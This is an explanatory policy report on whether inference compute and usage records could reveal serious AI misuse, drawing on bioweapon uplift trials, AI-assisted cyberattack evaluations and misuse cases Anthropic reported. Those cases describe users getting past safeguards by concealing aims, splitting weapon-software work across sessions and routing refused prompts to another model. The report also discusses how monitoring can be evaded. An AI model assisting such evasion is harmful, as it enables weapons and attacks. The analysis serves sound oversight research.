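# How much inference serious AI misuse needs, and whether it shows in aggregate compute data

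## What can totals of computing show about how AI is used?

AI misuse means using an AI system to do harm, for instance by helping to build a weapon, breaking into a computer network, running a propaganda campaign, defrauding people, monitoring a population or copying somebody else's model. Like legitimate use, misuse consumes computing power, which the companies that supply it meter for billing. Some writers on AI policy hope that this metering could help catch serious misuse. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points to banks as a precedent. The law already makes banks keep records and check identities to stop illicit flows of money, and companies that rent out computing power could do something similar for AI.

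A developer first trains a model in one very large computation, and people then run the finished model to get answers, which is called inference. Existing rules mostly concern training. Under the European Union's AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, or arithmetic operations (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*). *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared this threshold with the one in a since-revoked American executive order and with a voluntary British code, and found no provisions on inference in any of the three. Misuse by anyone other than the developer happens almost entirely during inference.

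### Tokens, exchanges and agents

A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about three quarters of an English word long. It takes in a sequence of tokens (the instructions, the question, any attached documents) and produces new ones, usually one at a time. One request and its reply make an exchange. The reply to a simple question might run to 500 tokens. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* uses this rather generous figure for a typical answer.

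An agent is a model that a program runs in a loop, with access to tools. The user gives a single instruction, such as to fix a bug in some software. The model writes a command, and the program carries it out, for example by opening a file or running a test. The program then adds the result to the text so far and sends all of it back to the model for the next command. It has to resend everything each time because the model keeps no memory between exchanges.

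The total number of tokens read grows faster than the transcript. If each round adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 tokens in the first round, 4,000 in the second and 100,000 in the fiftieth. Over the fifty rounds it reads 2.55 million tokens, though the final transcript is only 100,000 tokens long. Doubling the number of rounds would roughly quadruple the total.

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents built on eight models try to repair 500 real software faults, four times each. An average repair took about 1,200 times as many tokens as a conversation about code, and 3,500 times as many as a reasoning problem that the model answered in one go. Input tokens made up most of the difference. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) found the same imbalance in ordinary office use at the software company JetBrains,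 where the median call to a coding agent sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as came back.

This ratio varies between systems. *Tokenomics* (2026) found that input made up only 54% of all tokens in a system where several agents wrote software together. The rest were output and the model's intermediate reasoning. An agent's design affects how many tokens it uses, whatever its purpose.

### From tokens to computing work

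A simple rule turns tokens into FLOP. A model's parameters are the numbers that training has set, and for each token that the model processes, every active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. So:

FLOP ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The word "active" matters because many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, uses 37 billion out of 671 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, relied on the rule, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) still starts from it.

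A job of 100 million tokens on a model with 100 billion active parameters needs 2 × 10^19 FLOP (2 × 10^11 per token for 10^8 tokens). Companies seldom publish active parameter counts; 100 billion is Epoch AI's deliberately high guess for GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. An H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, can perform at most about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, but during inference much of that capacity sits idle while data moves in and out of memory. At a fifth of the peak, or about 2 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the job takes one chip about 28 hours. At a tenth of the peak, which Epoch AI thinks is more typical, it takes about 56 hours.

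Using 28 chip-hours on H100s costs $56 and takes 29 kilowatt-hours of electricity, about what an average American household uses in a day. This is based on Epoch AI's figures of about $2 an hour to rent an H100 and roughly one kilowatt to run it, including its share of the data centre's overhead. The EU's threshold for training compute is 500,000 times the computation done in those 28 chip-hours.

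The rule underestimates the computing needed for long inputs because it leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the earlier ones in its context. Attention takes more computing as the context gets longer. The GPT-3 paper ignored it because it was usually less than a tenth of the total, but it is too large to ignore when inputs are long. Epoch AI estimated that a query with 10,000 tokens of input uses about 2.5 watt-hours and one with 100,000 uses almost 40, which is about sixteen times the energy for ten times the text.

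The other correction is for caching. A server can store the intermediate results for text the model has already processed and reuse them for later tokens, as Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) explains. This saves a great deal of computing for agents, which send the same text repeatedly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of four coding agents, found that cached text made up 96% of their input. If 96 million of the 100 million tokens above came from a cache, the rule would apply only to the other 4 million, and the estimate would fall from 28 chip-hours to a little over one, plus the computing needed for attention. Applying the plain rule to agents' token totals will therefore usually overstate the computing used, perhaps by a factor of ten or more.

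The same total can also represent very different activities. 100 million tokens could be 200,000 chatbot answers at 500 tokens each, or about fourteen hard software repairs. The repair estimate is based on Bai and colleagues, who found that the problem using the most tokens took some 7 million more than the one using the fewest.

### Who holds which records

Records of inference exist at four levels of detail, and different parties hold them. A model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, serves a model to users. A compute provider rents out chips or data centre capacity. Some companies, such as Google, are both.

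| Level | What the records contain | Who normally holds them |
|---|---|---|
| Site or company totals | Energy, chip-hours or tokens for a whole data centre or service | The operator of the site or service; everyone else only if it publishes them |
| Customer totals | Chip-hours, tokens or spending for one customer | The compute provider or model provider that bills the customer, and the customer |
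| Account records | Volume, timing, payment and network data for one account | The model provider |
| Content | The prompts and the replies | The user, and the model provider unless it has agreed not to keep them |

Aggregate compute data means the totals in the first two rows. The totals for whole companies are extremely coarse. Google has put its own traffic at 1.2 billion tokens per second, so the 100-million-token job would equal less than a tenth of a second of that traffic. Energy is no better a guide to individual use. The data centres have power meters, but Ansari reviewed the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon and found that none of it gave a figure for the energy used by a single request.

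A compute provider has billing data for each customer and basic technical data on how its hardware runs. Heim and colleagues think this is probably enough to tell training from inference and to total the computing used, though finer details would require access to the customer's code and data. A customer may itself be a company with a million users, so its total may combine the activity of many people the provider doesn't know.

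Account records are much more detailed. For each request, the large model providers count input, output, reasoning and cached tokens, and they can trace the request to an account. The JetBrains study is a useful test, on benign use, of how much such records reveal about purpose. Agarwal and colleagues had token counts for 404 engineers over five weeks, but not the content of their requests. They also knew each engineer's role, team and recorded changes to the company's code, which is more than criminal investigators would usually start with. Together, these three factors explained 38% of the variation in token use between engineers and 13% of the week-to-week variation for the same engineer.

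Prompts and replies usually show what an AI was used for, if somebody has kept them. By default OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for 30 days, according to Ansari, and Google keeps its own for 60 or 90 days depending on the model. Some business customers obtain zero data retention, under which the provider stores neither prompts nor replies. If somebody downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are free to copy, and runs it on rented chips, no model provider is involved, and the compute provider sees only chip-hours and a bill. If they run it on their own machines, no outside company sees even the chip-hours.

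### The hope and the objection

The argument for monitoring inference is that harming many people, or keeping up an attack for long, takes a lot of inference and therefore a lot of chips. Most of the chips are in the data centres of a few large companies. On this argument, those companies could pick out the largest users and find out who they are, while leaving everyone else alone.

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that more inference lets an attacker run many copies of a model at once, which could make cyberattacks more effective and disinformation faster, larger and more personal. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, see some promise in automated searches for unusual patterns of use for tasks that are prone to misuse and benefit from a lot of inference, such as finding weaknesses in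 code.

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a scheme in which cloud companies would track inference and report to regulators when someone without authorisation used more computing to run a model than its developer had used to train it. For a model with 100 billion active parameters and 10^25 FLOP of training, the threshold would be 50 trillion tokens, at two FLOP per active parameter per token. Epoch AI quotes a figure of 60 trillion tokens for Meta's 85,000 employees in a single month. A threshold that high would flag large software companies doing ordinary work, and a 100-million-token job would have to grow 500,000-fold to reach it. A lower threshold would flag smaller users, including many more innocent ones.

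The objection goes deeper than where to put the line: the severity of a harm need not grow with the volume of inference behind it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers somebody who wants high performance on a small number of tasks, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon. That person has no reason to deploy a model at scale. Specialised models can need little computing too. When researchers turned MegaSyn, a tool for designing drugs, towards the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours. (A candidate on a screen is a long way from a weapon, and MegaSyn is no chatbot, but the computing was trivial.)

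Even hard questions may take little computing. Models give better answers to some problems when they run for longer, and Ord mentions using 1,000 times more computing on a hard mathematics problem than on an easy one. A 500-token reply from the 100-billion-parameter model takes 10^14 FLOP, and 1,000 times that amount would take one chip only about eight minutes.

Detecting misuse from compute totals depends on the assumptions that the harm takes a large volume of inference and that few legitimate users need as much. Ord's argument concerns the first assumption. Goemans and colleagues doubt the second even for their own example, because it is uncertain whether the inference behind such misuse is, or will remain, unusual enough for a cloud company to notice. Each assumption may hold for some harms and not others. For example, a fraud that needs a new conversation with each victim may take more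 inference than a recipe that somebody needs only once.

### Tokens used, tokens that mattered and harm done

A usage meter measures how many tokens an actor used, but not how many of those tokens affected what the actor achieved or how much harm followed. People often conflate these three quantities when they argue about inference and misuse.

Even in legitimate work, the number of tokens used is a poor guide to how much gets done. At JetBrains, engineers made only about 10% more commits (recorded changes to the code) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens as usual. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users (the 90th percentile) used between 39 and 240 times as many tokens as light users (the 10th). Some of those tokens surely went to useful work that never becomes a commit, such as research and planning, but some were wasted. Bai and colleagues gave the same agent the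 same fault to fix four times and found that the longest run typically used twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases thirty times as many. Success peaked at intermediate token use. In the runs that used many tokens, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

The tokens that made a difference are those without which the actor would have failed, taken longer, or needed more skilled help. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much more a person achieves with AI than without it. One exchange out of thousands may provide all of the uplift. If the answer in that exchange was also in a library book, the uplift may be close to nil, no matter how long the conversation was.

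Harm depends on much besides the amount of computing, including laboratory skill, whether the victim has updated the software, and luck. A large token count may even indicate failure. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 faults that none of the eight could repair than on those that all of them repaired, and Kimi-K2 used about 2 million more per problem.

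## How much AI use does help with a weapon take?

One proposal for catching bioterrorists who use AI depends on how many queries they would have to make. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a GPT-4-era essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that getting substantial help with a biological weapon from a model takes at least hundreds of queries, and possibly thousands.

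### Hundreds of questions or a handful

The essay considers a small team of people who want to commit bioterrorism but are not top experts in the relevant fields. Without AI, they would lack good ideas and get stuck in production, perhaps as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo did. A model would give them the advice that human experts would refuse to give. Redwood Research thinks this would take many hours of advice rather than five minutes, because a model is unlikely to give a useful answer to a question as broad as how to build a weapon, so the team would have to go back and forth with it. The main author, who admits they are not a biosecurity expert, says the assumption probably depends on which steps are the hard ones.

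The number of queries matters because each one gives the provider another chance to notice. If a monitoring system recognises a dangerous query only 5% of the time, somebody who needs 100 queries has a 0.95^100, or 0.6%, chance of getting them all through, so the system catches that person 99.4% of the time. Redwood Research uses this calculation to argue that fairly unreliable monitoring would be good enough. But the same system would catch somebody who needs 30 queries only 79% of the time, and somebody who needs ten only 40% of the time. The calculation also assumes that the chance of catching each query is independent of the others. A person who has found a way to disguise one query can probably disguise the next, so the real chances of catching them may be lower.

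In a footnote, the essay concedes that 1 to 30 queries might be dangerous if a model sometimes gave really good answers, such as a strong overall idea or a pointer to the ideal source. Redwood Research doubts that this would help much, but says its argument might depend on this.

It is more plausible that a few answers would be enough for people who already have skills, since someone stuck on one step of otherwise familiar work may need only one. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that users with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. It gives the example of CRISPR-GPT, a system of AI agents that junior researchers used to plan and carry out successful gene-editing experiments.

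However, that answer gives much uplift only to someone who could not get it without AI and can do nearly everything else. Nobody knows how common such people are, and the controlled trials so far have mostly studied novices.

### Trials on paper and on screen

Researchers measure uplift, or how much a model helps, by giving some people a model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026) describes a trial at Amazon in which 527 participants wrote plans for hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Those assigned to biology had passed at least one relevant college course but had no degree in the subject.

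One group planned for six hours with an ordinary search engine. Another had an unreleased model for the same length of time. A third group planned without the model, then came back for four hours to improve its plans using the model. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model.

Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the model raised a score by at least a tenth of its range, with statistical significance, for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this standard. After Amazon changed the model, it no longer exceeded the thresholds in a repeat of the test. The model gave no material uplift in biology, although the experts rated 19% of the model-assisted plans as equal to expert instruction or better. The test is demanding, and a smaller benefit could have failed it. The scores are also experts' guesses about plans that nobody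 carried out.

The participants and the model exchanged 27,766 prompts and responses across the four domains. Each of the 353 plans that involved the model took about 79 messages on average, spread over about 19 short conversations. That is fewer than Redwood Research's hundreds, but it covers only a day's work on a document. Gupta and colleagues reminded the experts that a real attacker might have weeks or months to prepare.

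In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect on problems that people can solve entirely at a computer. They gave 57 novices difficult questions and programming tasks from eight collections, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, and multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16. On three of the four collections with expert scores, the novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

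This trial partly supports both views of how many questions it takes. The participants recorded their best answer every half hour. On most of the collections, the scores of those with models improved over time while the scores of those without hardly changed, which suggests that long conversations helped. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them. On questions about molecular biology techniques, models alone scored 0.49, answering each question in a single exchange, while novices with models scored 0.25. The novices apparently spent much of their time getting a good answer out of the model or recognising one. A trained user might have needed far fewer exchanges.

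In one long virology exercise, participants scored 0.58 without the models and 0.53 with them, which was not a significant difference. All participants received the key scientific paper at the start. Zhang and colleagues think this removed the need to search the literature, the step where a model would have helped most.

Smaller planning trials have given mixed results. Gupta and colleagues list one that Anthropic ran in 2025, with eight to ten people per group. Participants did 2.53 times as well with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Claude Sonnet 4. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a trial in which ten novices used the company's own model, Beam, and ten used a Chinese model, Kimi K3. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. Since everyone had a model, this trial tested whether releasing Beam would add to the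 risk from Kimi K3, not whether either model was better than the internet.

### Trials in the laboratory

A plan leaves out the practical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial that included it. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with harmless materials. There were 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all. Of the participants, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, without the models' safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

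Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The people with models still tended to get further through the intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The range is wide because so few people finished. The trial's designers had expected success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them.

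The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and attended an average of 37 sessions, which comes to about 850 prompts each. That is within the range that Redwood Research thought necessary, but it was far from sufficient.

Total use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens per person. Hong and colleagues could test whether heavier users did better only for growing cells, the one task that enough people completed. They found no significant relationship between tokens per session and success, but their estimate is imprecise, so a moderate effect remains possible. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

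A common explanation for the poor results is tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire only through practice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) offer the additional explanation that the models gave bad advice. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they re-examined the conversations and laboratory notebooks from a DNA assembly task. The original analysis had credited 56 participants with choosing the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method in their last attempt. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

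Choosing the materials took only computer work, so a lack of laboratory skill cannot explain those failures. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, and they handle badly written prompts much better than the older ones did. A repeat of the trial today might therefore find more uplift, perhaps from fewer exchanges. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that inexperience is a weak protection in any case, because the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. They base this on their own and their colleagues' years of laboratory experience, not on a trial.

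Two other laboratory trials in Gupta and colleagues' list had only eight and ten participants. The first, by Anthropic, found no evidence of uplift. The second trial's results favoured the group with AI, but it was too small to be conclusive. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

None of these trials gave a model to trained biologists, which is the most important gap in the evidence. Gupta and colleagues excluded them on purpose, reasoning that such people can already plan an attack and that safety policies are mostly about whether a model creates new attackers. That is sensible for deciding whether to release a model, but the claim that a few answers could be enough for a skilled person remains untested. Average message counts also don't show how much the few successful participants used the models, or which exchanges helped them succeed.

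### Working scientists who used Claude

*Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic's September report on abuse of its Claude models, describes five cases in which working biologists used Claude for research that could serve both medicine and weapons. Anthropic does not assert that they intended harm. It banned them after they got around its restrictions on where people may use Claude and, in several cases, hid what they were working on.

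One researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic avian influenza and how it adapts to mammals. Claude helped with the scientific literature, study planning, data analysis and editing. Anthropic's classifiers, which screen conversations for dangerous content, block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used only Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class. Anthropic judged the uplift to be limited and mainly clerical, and thinks the research plan was at a very early stage.

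In another case, someone used the much stronger Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour, for research on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. Claude supplied the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The classifiers allowed the work because it focused on weakening a virus, though Anthropic notes that the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The request came through a reseller relay, a service that passes many customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls. The relay also carried tens of thousands of other messages in a few days.

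The grant writer may have received more help than the influenza researcher, despite exchanging far fewer messages with Claude. Claude did the intellectual work of a whole proposal for the grant writer, and mostly office work for the influenza researcher. But writing a proposal is far from carrying out an experiment, and virologists wrote proposals before AI. Anthropic gives no estimate of uplift for the grant.

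The influenza case also suggests that safeguards can increase the number of messages while reducing the help they provide, because a researcher who can use only a weak model may need more messages to get less help. In a third case, involving research on the chikungunya virus, the developer of an AI platform for scientists arranged for a model from one of Anthropic's competitors to handle prompts that Claude would refuse. Neither Anthropic's records nor the competitor's would then show the full number of messages.

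The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. The researchers presented their aims as largely therapeutic, and the classifiers mostly did not intervene. Anthropic designed the classifiers to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were working on new compounds.

### Biological design tools

Specialised biological models, as well as chatbots, could matter for biological weapons. *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes models that predict protein structures or design new molecules. Developers release many of them openly, so people can use them without a model provider seeing it.

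There are few public figures on how much compute such tools need. The best-known figure, MegaSyn's running time of under six hours, comes from chemistry. Converting it to FLOP would require details of the hardware, and it does not indicate what a large protein model would need. These tools may well need little compute, but the published figures do not support an estimate.

Language models could add to the total indirectly. Some developers withhold details of their tools, partly to prevent misuse, and AISI has built a test of whether coding agents can recreate such tools from limited public information. Anyone who tried to recreate one would use tokens on what looks like ordinary software development before designing any molecules.

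### Weapons that need software

Anthropic's report also covers six cases involving conventional weapons, three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. In four of them, users were developing software for the weapons or detailed proposals for it. These users generally knew the field already and had access to the hardware, but they still used Claude heavily, rather than just for a few answers, because they wanted labour more than knowledge.

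The Yemen case, which Anthropic labels GTG-87001, is the clearest example. A group in northern Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with a planned range of more than 2,000 km, and another set of missiles. It used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in place of human engineers to write guidance and control software. The group ran several agents at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third checking the first one's code. Claude also helped run flight simulations.

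Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests, but not all. The group concealed what the software was for and divided the work between sessions so that no single session revealed the whole project. The group eventually test-fired a rocket. The test seems to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon, but before losing its accounts, the group had built a simulation toolkit that runs offline without Claude.

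The other development projects also took a lot of work. A user in China produced 12 versions of an electronic warfare suite with about 16 software modules. Another had Claude write a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system and then criticise each draft as a hostile reviewer would. In Russia, a small team of apparent freelancers used Claude Code to write and test software for a swarm of attack drones.

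Work like this takes more inference than advice does because the model produces part of the weapon itself, running as a coding agent in long loops. A biologist who gets an answer from the model goes back to the laboratory, where the next stage of the work may use no tokens for days.

### The estimates in tokens

Anthropic gives no token counts for its weapons cases, so estimating their token use requires assumptions. The table assumes 5,000 tokens for each query or message in a conversation, including the earlier text that the model rereads.

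| Use | Published volume | Further assumptions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few very good answers | 1 to 30 queries (Redwood Research) | None | 5,000 to 150,000 |
| Long-running advice to a team | Hundreds to thousands of queries (Redwood Research) | 200 to 5,000 queries | 1 million to 25 million |
| One attack plan in the Amazon trial | About 79 messages (Gupta and colleagues) | Each message counts in full | 0.4 million |
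| Eight weeks in the laboratory | 23 prompts a day (Hong and colleagues) | 37 sessions | 4.3 million |
| Orthopoxvirus grant application | About an hour (Anthropic) | One exchange a minute, each adding 2,000 tokens to the text | 3.7 million |
| Avian influenza research | Thousands of messages (Anthropic) | 3,000 messages | 15 million |
| Missile guidance software | Several agents over a sustained period (Anthropic) | See below | 0.4 billion to 6.3 billion |

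The influenza estimate of 15 million tokens could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The total would be 2 million tokens with 1,000 messages of 2,000 tokens each, and 180 million with 9,000 messages of 20,000 tokens each. Processing 15 million tokens with a model that has 100 billion active parameters would take 3 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 chip running at a fifth of its peak speed could do that in about four hours, for roughly $8 in rent. The models in this case were probably smaller and cheaper to run. A coding agent would use about as many tokens on two hard software repairs as the researcher used in several weeks of messages.

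The laboratory trial provides a rough check on the figure of 5,000 tokens. That figure implies 4.3 million tokens for an average participant, but the heaviest user's total in Hong and colleagues' trial was only 1.4 million. They describe this total as tokens consumed in one place and tokens generated in another, so it may leave out text that the models reread. If it includes that text, 5,000 is too high for this kind of conversation, and the other estimates should probably be lower too.

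The guidance software is the most uncertain entry, because Anthropic does not say how long the group worked or how much its agents did. The upper figure assumes three agents, each doing five jobs a day for 60 working days, with each job using 7 million tokens, as a hard software repair would. The lower figure assumes one job a day per agent for 20 days, which is still 28 times the influenza estimate.

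By the simple rule for converting tokens to computing work, processing 6.3 billion tokens would take almost 1,800 chip-hours and cost about $3,500. With 96% of the text cached, the processing would take about 70 chip-hours, plus the computing for attention. Google's services process that many tokens in about five seconds.

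## How much inference does a cyberattack take?

Agents can do much of the work of a cyberattack, as with the missile software in Yemen. An agent can read a program's code, run a command against a target and see at once whether it worked, so it can work for hours with little human help. The inference needed ranges from about 100,000 tokens for a script to tens of billions for a campaign against many organisations.

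### A script and a working exploit

The smallest job is writing a malicious script, such as a short program that tries a known attack on an outdated server. If a chatbot produces one in ten exchanges, each adding 2,000 tokens, and the model processes the whole conversation again at each exchange, it processes 110,000 tokens.

Beginners often need more help than that. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, describe an earlier RAND trial in which participants used the chatbots of August 2025 to work on capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden piece of text. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to try. In 2026 the researchers gave the same challenges to Claude Code running on two publicly available models. It solved each one in under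 an hour, with prompts that showed no knowledge of hacking, and the whole set cost less than $20. At about a dollar per million tokens, roughly what other testers have paid for agents on Claude models, that is under 20 million tokens.

Writing an exploit, code that uses a flaw in a program to take control of it, can take more inference than this whole set of challenges did. In *On the Coming Industrialisation of Exploit Generation with LLMs*, the security researcher Sean Heelan describes an experiment from January 2026 with agents built on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The agents had to exploit a previously unknown flaw in QuickJS, a small program that runs JavaScript code. They wrote more than 40 distinct exploits across six scenarios with different goals and protections. GPT-5.2 solved all six and Opus 4.5 solved four.

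Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, and a full run on Opus 4.5 cost about $30. Most challenges took less than an hour. The hardest took GPT-5.2 just over three hours, 50 million tokens and about $50. But Heelan had four agents working on it in parallel, so the total cost was nearer $150, or about 150 million tokens at the same price, which is three times the figure for the successful run alone.

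QuickJS is also an easy target compared with a web browser. Heelan estimates that the JavaScript engines in Chrome and Firefox are at least ten times as large and as complex. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking ability, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, did find and exploit a flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine. One of the browser's main protections was switched off for the test, and Irregular gives no token count.

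### What a larger budget buys

Testers normally stop an agent once it has used a set number of tokens, called its budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, the British institute and Irregular raised the budgets far above the usual level. The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

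As an illustration, AISI describes a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That 25-fold increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. At the same rate, adding another 25 points would take another 25-fold increase, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

Some tasks can't be solved with a small token budget. About 8% of AISI's narrow tasks, which test particular skills such as finding a weakness in a website, were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even with the 50 million limit, the average run cost around $10 and the most expensive less than $60.

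Longer tasks need more tokens, as one would expect. For 78 cyber tasks and 211 software engineering tasks, AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled human would need with the fewest tokens any tested agent needed. The relationship is roughly a power law:

tokens ∝ (human time)^k, with k between about 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens if k is 1, and about 1.6 times as many if k is 0.7. In AISI's summary, an agent needs thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work.

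Those round numbers rise faster than the formula allows. An hour-long task should need at most 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, so if the one-minute task takes 5,000 tokens, the hour-long one should take no more than 300,000. If an hour's work takes 3 million tokens, a 40-hour week should take no more than 120 million. AISI does mention a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild a piece of software, which would take an engineer weeks. But the longest narrow cyber task takes an expert only 12 hours, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, so any figure for a week of hacking is an extrapolation.

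More tokens help a model only if it can use them to make progress. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested a system it calls Model E on Cybench, a public collection of capture-the-flag challenges. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failures, yet a much larger budget hardly improved its results. On the tasks it could solve, gains slowed markedly after 150,000 tokens. This fits AISI's finding that older models level off early while newer ones keep improving.

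The link between inference and success may also be weaker for defence. In *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), success on Cybench rose with the money and tokens spent, but on a set of defensive exercises the runs that spent most did not necessarily do best. Claude Opus 4.8 got the top score on those exercises with comparatively few tokens.

The software around the model can matter as much as the budget. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026) compares agent programs running the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro on ten tasks that involve finding flaws. One program solved all ten for $8.58, while another solved half of them for $49.34. The second program cost more than eleven times as much per solved task ($9.87 against $0.86). It handled its history crudely, which may have made it repeat work. A careless attacker may therefore show up much more clearly in usage records than a competent one doing the same damage.

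Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failures, divided by the number that succeed. The same calculation works for tokens. In AISI's illustration, short attempts use 2 million tokens and succeed 5% of the time, so each success takes 40 million tokens. Long attempts use up to 50 million tokens and succeed 30% of the time, so each success takes up to 167 million. On these numbers, an attacker with many similar targets would use fewer tokens per success by giving up early and trying the next target.

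That advice fails for a task that no short attempt can solve, because the cost per success is infinite at low budgets. AISI and Irregular found that on difficult challenges, the cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises. Beyond a certain point, the agent is mostly using tokens on runs where it is stuck or has already made a fatal mistake, so even a rich attacker would have reason to stop attempts at that point.

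### Breaking into one network

A real intrusion links many such tasks. To test this, AISI builds simulated company networks called cyber ranges. The Last Ones, the range with the most published results, has about 20 machines in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* compares nine models on this range. All had runs of up to 10 million tokens, and all but the two oldest also had runs of up to 100 million. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected organisations, was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

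AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in three of ten. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, which no model had solved before, in three of ten attempts. No model has completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

An update to one model roughly halved the inference needed for the same break-in. With a budget of 100 million tokens per attempt, the model succeeded in three in ten attempts before the update and six in ten after it. That is at most 333 million tokens per success before the update and 167 million after, and somewhat less if successful runs stopped early.

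A customer's spending on the same number of tokens could differ by a factor of 70 depending on the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts a run of 100 million tokens at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6. It estimates $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese open-weight models. GLM-5.2 got as far into the network as Opus 4.5, but DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5.

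The Last Ones is easier than most real targets. The agent starts with access to the network, AISI has planted flaws for it to find, nobody is defending the network, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. AISI therefore built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. Zero Energy imitates a company doing sensitive research, has stronger protections, and contains no planted route for an attacker, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

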